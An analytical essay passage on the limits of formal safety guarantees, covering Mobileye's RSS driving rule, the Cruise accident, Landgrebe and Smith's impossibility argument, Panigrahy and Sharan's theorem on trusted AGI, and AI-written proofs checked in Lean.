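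An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model derived from that theory, or in the calculations. Ord and his colleagues collected evidence that mistakes in calculation are common. Hospital staff, for instance, get drug doses wrong in about 1–2% of cases, and a search routine in the standard Java libraries contained a bug that went unnoticed for nine years. A proof assistant guards only against mistakes in calculation.

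### Mobileye's formal rule for driving

Engineers have still tried to give driverless cars a safety guarantee. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua 2017). They promised that a car following their rule would never cause an accident. They did not promise that it would never be in one, because a car with others on every side can't stop them from hitting it, and the only way to rule that out is to keep the car off the road.

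Take two cars in one lane. The authors worked out the safe gap from the worst case they considered reasonable. The front car, travelling at speed *v_f*, suddenly brakes at the rate *b_max*. The rear car, travelling at *v_r*, takes *t* seconds to respond and happens to be accelerating at the rate *a* all that time. Then it brakes at the rate *b_min* or harder until it stops. The gap must be at least:

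```
v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)
```

If this is negative, the required gap is zero. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the rear car takes half a second to respond, *a* is 2 metres per second per second, *b_min* is 5 and *b_max* is 8. The rear car speeds up to 21 metres per second and covers 10.25 metres while responding, then covers another 44.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 29.35 metres.

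The proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front resembles the proof about the water tank. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the car must respond as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Each dangerous episode therefore begins at a safe gap and ends without a collision, however many episodes there are. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of this part of RSS, written in a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's choices with continuous motion.

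The authors extended the rule to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blind corners. They proved that if everyone on the road obeyed it, nobody would collide. The guarantee for a single car rests on several assumptions:

- The car in front never brakes harder than *b_max* or rolls backwards.
- The car itself responds within *t* seconds and can brake at least as hard as *b_min*.
- Pedestrians start, stop and turn within set limits. In one example, a person who is standing still can move only half a metre before stopping again.
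- Road users whom the car can't see keep to reasonable speeds and don't suddenly cut in.
- The car knows the positions and speeds of everyone it has to respond to.

In the worked example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. It stops 5 metres sooner, and the rear car hits it at about 7 metres per second (16 mph). This meets Duhem's condition in that we can calculate the effect of a given error, but the collision speed rises quickly with the error. If the gap is 1 metre too short, the cars still collide at over 3 metres per second.

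Engineers could choose a higher *b_max* to be safe, but the gaps would grow. At the extreme, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would be 54 metres. The paper proposes that regulators settle on reasonable values, which drivers could then assume of each other. In Lee's terms, this is an attempt to turn a scientific model of traffic into an engineering one. It works only in part, because a regulation can make a driver who brakes too hard responsible for a crash without preventing it.

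Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can allow too small a gap because it compares only where the two cars stop, and they can collide before then. Suppose the front car in the example can brake only at 5 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 10 m/s². The formula then allows a gap of zero, because the rear car needs much less distance to stop. But the rear car gains on the front one for the first 1.2 seconds, and the two collide unless they start at least 2.1 metres apart. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but they mention this only in passing.

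Mobileye's researchers wanted the probability of a fatal accident to be no more than one in a billion per hour of driving. They put the figure for human drivers at one in a million. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that their safety argument is seriously flawed, and that the car would then be about as dangerous as a human driver. The formula Ord and his colleagues used gives an overall risk of about one in ten million per hour, a hundred times the target.

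Koopman and colleagues also asked what happens to *b_min* on real roads. Braking depends on tyres, slope, curves, brake temperature and ice, all of which can change during an emergency stop. In the worked example, a wet patch that halved the rear car's braking would raise the safe gap from 29 metres to 73. Few people would want to use a car that always allowed for the worst case.

Their solution was to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove safety separately in each. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which region it is in. This is the same separation as in the Bayesian example, where a theorem holds with certainty for each model and there is a probability that the model fits.

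### Learning inside a fixed limit

RSS doesn't depend on how a car chooses its route, speed or lane. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design that uses this. One controller, which may be a learned system that nobody can explain, does the ordinary driving. A second controller performs only the proper responses, such as braking. A switch gives control to the second controller when the RSS condition fails, and returns it once the condition holds with some margin. The safety proof covers the switch and the second controller, so the learned driver can change often without affecting the proof.

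Lee accepts this kind of arrangement. Near the end of his talk, he recommended limiting what an AI can do, as an airliner's controls limit what a pilot can do. He also suggested treating an AI as a noisy sensor, since engineers have long experience with those. These suggestions soften "Pick One!" considerably, because they let engineers have certainty in one part of a machine and learning in another.

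But the two parts are not independent. The switch depends on information about how far away everything is, and a driverless car gets much of that information from learned perception. If perception misses a pedestrian, the switch will treat the gap to her as safe even if it is not.

### Would the rule have covered the accident?

Cruise had its own software, so the question is hypothetical, but Koopman gives enough detail to attempt an answer.

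The woman first crossed in front of the taxi, which sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. RSS would probably have allowed the taxi to speed up, because it requires braking only when the distance becomes unsafe. With the parameters used above, the safe distance from a stationary person at 13.5 mph is about 8 metres. Judging from the reported speeds, the taxi was at least twice that far from her when she left its lane.

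She then stopped in the next lane, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The collision broke two of the assumptions behind the guarantee. The Nissan's driver had not responded properly to a pedestrian in the road, and the impact threw the woman much farther and faster than a person can move on foot.

She entered the taxi's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it. The taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph, for which the safe distance is almost 13 metres. Under RSS, a car is not to blame for hitting someone who steps out against the signal at less than the safe distance, but the taxi would still have had to brake after the response time. It sent its braking command about 0.53 seconds after she entered the lane, only slightly later than a half-second response time would allow.

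RSS also has a stricter rule that a car must avoid any accident it can without causing another. The investigators found that the taxi would not have hit her if it had braked the moment she entered the lane, so the rule required it to brake then. But by then it could no longer track her reliably, and at first it reacted only to an unidentified object in its path.

The dragging is the clearest case. A stopped car must not start while the situation is dangerous, as it is when a person is under the wheels. A taxi that obeyed this rule and knew where she was would have stayed still. The guarantee would have failed because it assumes that the car knows where everyone is, and this taxi did not.

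Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered that assumption. They proposed three sensing systems, based on different technologies, that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system has one chance in 100,000 of missing a danger, and the same chance of reporting a danger that isn't there. If the systems fail independently, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most about 6 in 10 billion. If whatever causes one system to fail also causes the others to fail, the limit rises to 6 in 100,000.

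The accident suggests how failures can occur together. The taxi's own body blocked its lidar (laser) sensors' view of the woman, and her legs appeared in the camera image at an angle the software did not recognise. Almost any outward-looking sensor would struggle to detect someone touching the car or lying under it, so the assumption that failures are independent is weakest in the kind of situation where the dragging happened.

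### The record on the road

Mobileye's researchers proposed a formal rule partly because they thought road statistics could never establish safety. At 30 mph, their figure for human drivers works out to one fatal accident every 30 million miles. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the software.

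Driverless fleets have since collected a lot of evidence about safety. Waymo, Google's sister company, reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injury and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 crashes in Waymo's safety data, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

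These are the company's own figures, but an outside study is consistent with them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared crash rates over about 50 million driverless miles. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

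This driving record is much better evidence than Mobileye's researchers expected anyone to have, and for most passengers it is probably a better reason to trust the car than any theorem. It reflects the effects of bad perception, worn brakes and reckless drivers, so nobody has to list them as assumptions. It is also largely independent of the formal argument. Ord and his colleagues noted that a second, independent argument reduces the risk from a flaw in the first, so a company with both a proof and a good record has a stronger case for safety than it would with only one.

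The record is still far too short to test the target of one death in a billion hours, since 270 million miles is less than 1% of the 30 billion miles driven in that time. Waymo has presumably changed its software many times over that distance, so the figures combine results from different versions of the software.

The crash figures also come from particular places. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the insurers' study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. These figures don't show how the same cars would do on an unmapped mountain road.

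Koopman recounts that after the 2023 accident, Cruise's leaders kept their taxis on the road for several weeks, citing the fleet's overall safety record and calling the event "extremely rare". It may well have been rare, but an average over ordinary trips contains almost no information about what a car will do when a person is trapped underneath it. Engineers have to anticipate that case, or build a car that stays put when it can't identify what it has just hit.

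## The human brain and the argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Lee allowed that a machine could be intelligent if its makers gave up certainty. But Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that mathematics rules out ever building a machine as intelligent as a person. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) kept the core argument. If mathematics can describe as little as they claim, formal guarantees are in doubt too, because a guarantee is a theorem about a formal model.

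### The argument

In the foreword to the book, the authors reduce their case to a few premises:

1. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to be at least comparable in intelligence to human beings. This is a matter of definition.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that lets them predict its behaviour.
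4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they don't appeal to a soul, but they argue that nobody can use those laws to work out what the brain will do.

Everything depends on what counts as complex. The authors contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict from equations and the rules of logic. Machines are logic systems, and the solar system comes close to being one. A complex system has at least one of seven marks, which Simon (2023) lists in a review of the book. In plain words:

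- It evolves. Parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear.
- Its parts differ in kind, and what they do to each other depends on what they are, as with the proteins in a cell.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages don't reveal where it will go.
- It is driven. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- It depends on context. The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
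- It is chaotic. Small differences at the start grow into large ones.

The authors think human intelligence has all seven marks. A nuclear reactor is a logic system in normal operation but becomes a complex one when it gets out of control.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) uses a gamble to illustrate non-ergodicity, the least familiar item on the list. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round. Over many rounds, most players win and lose about equally often, so almost all of them go broke even though the average grows.

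The authors use this idea to explain why machine learning cannot be trusted to perform well in the future. Tests measure how a learned system performs on data similar to its training data. The authors write that if the process that produces the data changes, good results provide "no guarantee as to future performance", and they think human affairs always change in this way.

The warning about change is correct because a learned system has trouble when its situation differs from its training, but a process can be non-ergodic without causing that difference. Suppose someone tosses a coin once, then writes that same result in a diary every day for ever. The process is non-ergodic, since any one diary contains only heads or only tails, while the average over many diaries is half and half. Yet anyone who has read the first page can predict the rest.

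### What kind of impossibility?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, wrote one of the fullest replies to the book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2023), he wrote that "cannot" could mean either that mathematicians have no way to model complex systems at present or that no way could ever exist.

The authors claim the latter, and say they mean impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics". One of their examples is the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport found no proof of that kind in the book. He found a survey of existing methods and their failures, and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who, according to the authors, had concluded that the necessary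 mathematics would never be developed. Rapaport remarked that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

Rapaport also doubted that a machine needs a perfect model. Human drivers are not perfect, and a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range. He drew on Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that thinking, like modelling, must leave things out to work at all. If people manage with partial models, Rapaport argued, perhaps machines can too.

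The two authors replied that perfection was never one of their premises. They argued that nobody can model the relevant behaviour at any level of exactness, not even the behaviour of a parrot looking for food in an unfamiliar situation. They said that mathematics describes regularities and cannot describe irregular behaviour, because human mathematical skill has limits that are almost certainly biological.

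They are right that Rapaport misread them. As Simon explains, they call a model adequate if its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand, so "adequate" does not mean "perfect". But this gives them more to prove, because they must show that every possible model falls short of a fairly modest standard. Also, a limit that comes from human biology is not an a priori truth of mathematics.

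In their later paper, Landgrebe and Smith move further towards Rapaport's position. They say that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state for the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain, but deny that they consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once known. They call this obstacle "in-practice unobtainability", which is close to what Rapaport said they had shown. It is a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle, but an engineer may not need to do that to build an intelligent machine.

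### Coping with hurricanes

Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, questioned whether people do what the authors think machines cannot. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024), he asked what it means to say that people cope with a complex world. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the weather or the market, people don't cope. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, computers can do that too.

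Simon also distinguished emulating a particular system from creating a new one of the same kind. Forecasters can't predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Uploading a particular person's mind might require the accuracy that forecasters lack, but an AGI would only have to be a new example of an intelligent system.

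The authors accepted that the argument about coping was flawed as Simon had written it out, but denied that it was their argument. Simon had also mentioned the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules and produce very complicated patterns. The authors answered that a program can produce output like that of a complex system without being a complex system, and said the same about ChatGPT. They doubted that anyone could engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground or to answer a heckler with a witty remark.

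This leaves the hurricane comparison unanswered and concedes more than they seem to notice. If a machine's output is good enough for the work, the machine can do the work, and an employer has little reason to ask whether the process inside it counts as complex.

### A chaotic rule with a guarantee

Landgrebe and Smith are as firm about guarantees as they are about intelligence. In passages Rapaport quotes, they say that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", and that nobody can attain it where complex systems are involved. They also say that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport took this to be about how long the calculations would take, but it makes more sense as a remark about chaos, in which small errors grow roughly exponentially.

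How much chaos rules out can be seen in a textbook example that fits on one line. Let *x* be the size of an insect population, as a fraction of some maximum, and let the population a year later be:

```
next x = 3.9 × x × (1 − x)
```

The table follows two populations that differ at first by one part in a million of the maximum.

| Year | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 |
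| 10 | 0.0980 | 0.0979 |
| 20 | 0.293 | 0.332 |
| 25 | 0.737 | 0.417 |

A forecast that starts from the wrong one of these values is useless by year 25. The error grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year on average, so even a count a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 14 years.

Suppose the rule is slightly wrong as well, so that each year the real population differs from the formula's answer by up to 0.01 in either direction. We can still prove that a population that starts between 0.0476 and 0.985 will stay between those limits for ever.

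The formula gives its largest answer, 0.975, when *x* is 0.5. Adding the greatest possible error makes 0.985, so the population never goes above the upper limit. Within the interval, the formula gives its smallest answers at the two ends, about 0.177 at 0.0476 and 0.0576 at 0.985. Subtracting the greatest possible error from 0.0576 leaves just over 0.0476, so the population never goes below the lower limit. If the population is inside the interval one year, it is therefore inside it the next year and every year after that.

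The same reasoning applied to the water tank. Nobody can say how many insects there will be in 25 years, but they will certainly not die out if the yearly error never exceeds 0.01. The proof holds for any pattern of errors within this limit, even if their character changes from year to year or an enemy chooses them. The kind of change that makes a learned system's test results unreliable therefore does not affect the proof, as long as the errors stay within the limit.

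If the errors can reach 0.02, the guarantee fails. A population of 0.5 could then rise to 0.995, for which the formula gives 0.0194, and an error of −0.02 would wipe out the population. So the guarantee meets both parts of Duhem's condition, since the conclusion holds under small errors and we know roughly how large they can get before it fails.

By contrast, any error, however small, removes the certainty that a point on Hadamard's surface will never escape. Both systems are chaotic, so chaos can't explain the difference. Near either end of the insects' interval, the rule moves the population inward by at least as much as the error can move it outward. On Hadamard's surface, nothing pushes a point back once it has strayed slightly from a path that never escapes.

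Chaos destroys guarantees about exactly where a system will be in the distant future, but guarantees about the near future can still hold. If the insect rule is exact, an error in the first count can grow at most 3.9-fold a year, so a count accurate to a millionth gives a forecast accurate to a thousandth for five years. Gravity can make the motion of three or more bodies chaotic, but as Simon points out, NASA has collected samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought them home. A guarantee that a system will stay within some region can hold forever, but only if the region is right. A guarantee that the insect population will never fall below 0.1 would be false, as year 10 in the table shows.

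The insect rule is complex by the authors' standard, since one mark is enough to make a system complex. They might reply, correctly, that a formula with one variable is nothing like a brain. Nobody knows a formula for a brain, an interval that its behaviour never leaves, or a limit on the error. This is a much better reason to doubt a guarantee about a brain than the exponential growth of errors is.

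### Errors that have no size

The proof about the insects works because the error is a number. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues on his website Meaningness that most knowledge has no numerical error of this kind. An electrical engineer who treats an amplifier's output as proportional to its input knows the range of inputs for which this nearly holds, and can put a limit on the error. When a biologist calls a stretch of DNA a gene, the stretch may be a gene, not be one, or "sort of" be one, but the biologist cannot give a margin of error.

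Chapman thinks statements about such things are usually true enough to get a job done, provided many conditions hold. He calls these conditions "usualness conditions" and says people typically can't list them all.

The objection matters for safety because the words people most want in a specification, such as "harm" and "deceive", are more like "gene", a vague category, than "voltage", a measurable quantity. Engineers can substitute a quantity, as Mobileye's researchers did when they turned careful driving into a minimum distance. Duhem's condition then applies to the distance, but "careful driving" is still vague, so it remains open whether keeping that distance is enough. In the Cruise accident, for example, the most harmful decision was to move a car that had already stopped.

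Another option is to measure how often a program's judgement of what is harmful agrees with people's. The result is a frequency in the sampled cases, so Landgrebe and Smith's warning about changed conditions fully applies to it.

People can sometimes make the world fit a category, which makes vagueness much less of a problem. Chip manufacturers do this with the voltages that count as 0 and 1. Chapman's essay acknowledges this, noting that it took decades of research and billions of dollars to make transistors conform to their specifications. No comparable effort could make everything people do to each other fall clearly under "harm" or "not harm".

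### Machines built without a predictive model

Experience since the book came out counts against the premise that engineers need a model that predicts a system's behaviour. The developers of the language models of 2025 and 2026 wrote a training procedure that adjusted billions of numbers until the program predicted text well, and then trained it further on tasks. They did not start from a model of the brain or from equations that predicted what their programs would say. They generally have to run such a program to find out how it will answer a new question.

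The authors could reply that the trained program is itself a mathematical model. They call language models partial models of a complex system, and *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares partial emulations of the mind to weather forecasts. But if partial models count, the dispute is about how much a partial model can do, and people have to settle that by building one and testing it.

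Some of Landgrebe and Smith's other remarks also weaken the premise. Replying to two other critics, they said that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres, and that engineers need a way to test a machine, though not necessarily a mathematical way. Their *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* credits progress, in its introduction, to flexible heuristics that let people intervene in the world without describing it fully. If engineers can develop brakes largely by testing, it is hard to see why they could not develop an intelligent program the same way.

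In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith criticise the tests used as evidence that language models are capable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems taken from real software projects. The best models scored nearly 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions, presumably because the solutions were in the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that was not public, leading models scored only about 23% when it was released, although Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also harder.

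These findings are a good reason to distrust the 80%, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which made the models look worse than they were. The 23% on long, unfamiliar tasks was already hard to reconcile with the authors' prediction that machines will be unable to handle material that wasn't in their training data. AI systems have since proved theorems that no one had proved before, so those proofs can't have been in the training data.

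Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test is not evidence that an ability is missing. In a footnote, they call language models "very effective and efficient" at software engineering if people carefully review the output. Driverless taxis now carry passengers without the proof that Landgrebe and Smith considered necessary. This doesn't show how far the method will go, but it removes their reason for thinking that it cannot reach human intelligence.

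An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) suggested that the book's argument is really about safety. The reviewer wrote that people build things they don't understand all the time, so complexity doesn't prevent them from building AI, but it will always defeat attempts at formal safety guarantees.

The reviewer was right to separate the two questions. Developers who rely on training and testing can produce an ability without being able to say when it will fail, which is why somebody has to review the output carefully. But "for ever" is too strong, because a guarantee can require much less than a prediction. The proof about the insects needed only an interval and a limit on the yearly error. Engineers can often find the equivalents for a pump or a brake, but nobody has yet worked out what the interval would be for a program that talks to millions of strangers.

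## AI systems that prove theorems and the limits on infallible machines

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing, Alan Turing (1947) argued that people would have to tolerate mistakes from an intelligent machine. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that several mathematical theorems state almost the same thing. This sounds like Lee's "Pick One!", but Turing meant it as a defence of machine intelligence.

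Turing was answering an objection based on a proof that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built for that job must fail to answer for some formulas. A mathematician given one of those formulas would look for new methods of proof and, according to the objection, ought to reach a decision eventually. In a 1948 report, Turing named the theorems behind the objection. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A few years later, Alonzo Church and Turing had shown that no procedure can tell, for every formula of logic, whether it has a proof.

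Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, and their colleagues forgive them and let them try again. Programmers could likewise let a machine occasionally give a wrong answer when it would otherwise give none. The theorems apply only to machines that never make mistakes, so they put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that sometimes does.

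In 1948 Turing gave the example of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose teacher asked him to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. Gauss is supposed to have spotted the pattern and written down 483 at once. Turing imagined a later sum, 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, in which the ninth number was 112 instead of the expected 111. Gauss might have used his shortcut again and been wrong by one, while a less intelligent child who added the numbers one at a time would have got it right.

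### What no program can decide

Textbooks now usually present Turing's theorem as the halting problem, which Landgrebe and Smith cited. Suppose someone offers us a program *A* that is meant to tell, for any program, whether that program eventually stops. We can write a short program *G* that asks *A* about *G* itself and then does the opposite:

```
program G:
    if A(G) = "stops" then loop forever
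    else stop
```

*G* runs for ever if *A* answers "stops", and stops if *A* answers "does not stop". Either answer is wrong, so *A* can avoid a mistake about *G* only by giving no answer.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. This applies to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, but not to whether its text contains the word "while", because that is a question about the text.

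Rice's theorem is about procedures that must handle every program, so it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. The proof for the water tank's controller took a paragraph, and the one for the seL4 kernel took a large team effort. Other short programs are much harder to reason about. One such program starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, stopping when it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this program always stops, and mathematicians have struggled with it for nearly a century. Engineers who want a verified program can avoid this trouble by writing one that is easy to reason about, as VIPER's designers tried to do with their chip.

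### Safe, trusted and as good as a person

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the argument about *G* into a theorem about AI. They gave strict definitions to three words:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe, whether because of a proof, tests or both.
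- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They proved that no system can be all three. Suppose *A* is safe and always gives some answer. It can't answer "stops" about *G*, because that would be false. So it answers something else, and *G* stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is safe can use this reasoning to prove that *G* stops. *A* can never give that answer, so people can solve a problem that *A* can't.

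The full proof replaces the call to *A* with a record of *A*'s steps, so it covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run for ever. Similar results hold for planning and for finding routes through very large networks. In a version with a deadline, a safe system must answer "don't know" about a certain program unless it computes for nearly the whole time allowed, even though a short proof settles the question. Retraining doesn't remove the limit, because the new system has its own *G*.

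The limit also remains under a slightly looser definition of safety, which lets a system answer at random as long as its chance of answering "halts" is within 0.25 of the chance that the program really halts. The paper shows that any such system that always finishes its work must abstain completely on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

The theorem is less alarming than its title suggests, because "safe" here has little to do with harm. A program that answers "don't know" to everything is safe, and so is one that gives flawless instructions for making a poison. For the FORC 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan changed "safety" to "accuracy" and "AGI" to "human-level reasoning", which describe the result better. They had already cautioned in 2025 that people who deploy AI may rely on more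 practical meanings of safety and trust, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

Humans have an advantage in the proof only because *G* is built to contradict *A* instead of them. Suppose *G* instead asked a scrupulously accurate person called Alice whether it would stop, and then did the opposite of what she predicted. Alice could never correctly say that *G* will stop, though everyone else could. A second AI system could find out whether the original *G* stops by running it and waiting for *A* to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than machines, and they distinguish their result from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem puts human mathematicians beyond any machine.

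Turing's remedy of letting *A* make mistakes doesn't help *A* with *G*, because "stops" is false whenever *A* outputs it. But people can then no longer rely on their own proof, which assumed that *A* makes no mistakes.

So the theorem rules out an adviser that never errs, is trusted never to err, and matches people on every problem they can prove. An adviser could still be safe and trusted and outdo people on every problem they bring to it, as long as it abstains on programs like *G*. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that self-referential questions may come up in practice as systems become more general, and an agent that tries to prove something about its own rewritten code does face such questions.

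### Finding a proof and checking one

Mathematicians can use a fallible machine without accepting its mistakes by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. No procedure can decide for every formula whether a proof exists. But a program can check any proof written in a formal language by comparing each step with the rules, and this check always finishes.

Lean is the proof assistant most mathematicians now use for this. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Its kernel, a small part of the program, checks every proof.

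On 8 September 2026 OpenAI used Lean to back up a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms. The vortex gets thinner and faster, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean in a form that the checker accepted.

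No human referee could have followed all that work, but anyone can run the checker. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that readers therefore don't have to take the company's word for the mathematics.

The proof is about equations, and it exposes a limit on how they can model a real fluid. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it at some point before the speeds become infinite. OpenAI notes that one would then have to follow the individual particles.

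In November, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the same gap between theorem and world appeared. The conjecture comes from linear programming, the mathematics of making the best use of limited resources. The permitted choices form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the classic simplex method searches for the best one by moving along the edges from corner to corner. On a cube, which has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, 3 edges are enough to get from any corner to any other. The conjecture was that the number of edges needed never grows faster than some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. If it is false, a simplex method that visits only exact corners can't always be efficient.

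In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. De Millo and his colleagues had expected belief to grow out of reading and discussion, but here a specialist believed the result first, and discussion still followed. Kalai, who had led an online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, describes experts exchanging emails and a colleague planning a seminar to study the results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

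Huiberts expects the result to have little practical effect. The smallest solid in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, a figure she got from an AI system. More importantly, real simplex software uses rounded arithmetic and often shifts the limits of a problem slightly. She and her colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with shifted limits runs in polynomial time. She calls the exact model "a gross oversimplification". Duhem's condition fails here, fortunately, because the unfavorable result no longer holds when the premises change slightly.

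Checking these proofs in Lean matters because the systems that write them make mistakes. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

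### Faults in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language. But the disproof was invalid, so the conjecture remained open.

De Moura (2026) explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that when the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it built a helper definition that dropped some of the inputs before the kernel had checked them. Someone could hide an expression of the wrong type in one of those inputs and use it to prove a contradiction. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, they could then make the kernel accept anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a short example.

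Nanoda checked the place that the kernel missed, but Kumar used an old version with an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed. That version wrongly accepted the expression hidden there.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared storing proofs for them to towing a spare car that breaks down too. He also admitted that users had found similar bugs in his own proof assistant, Isabelle. De Moura replied in effect that the method still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs. He is right in this case, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

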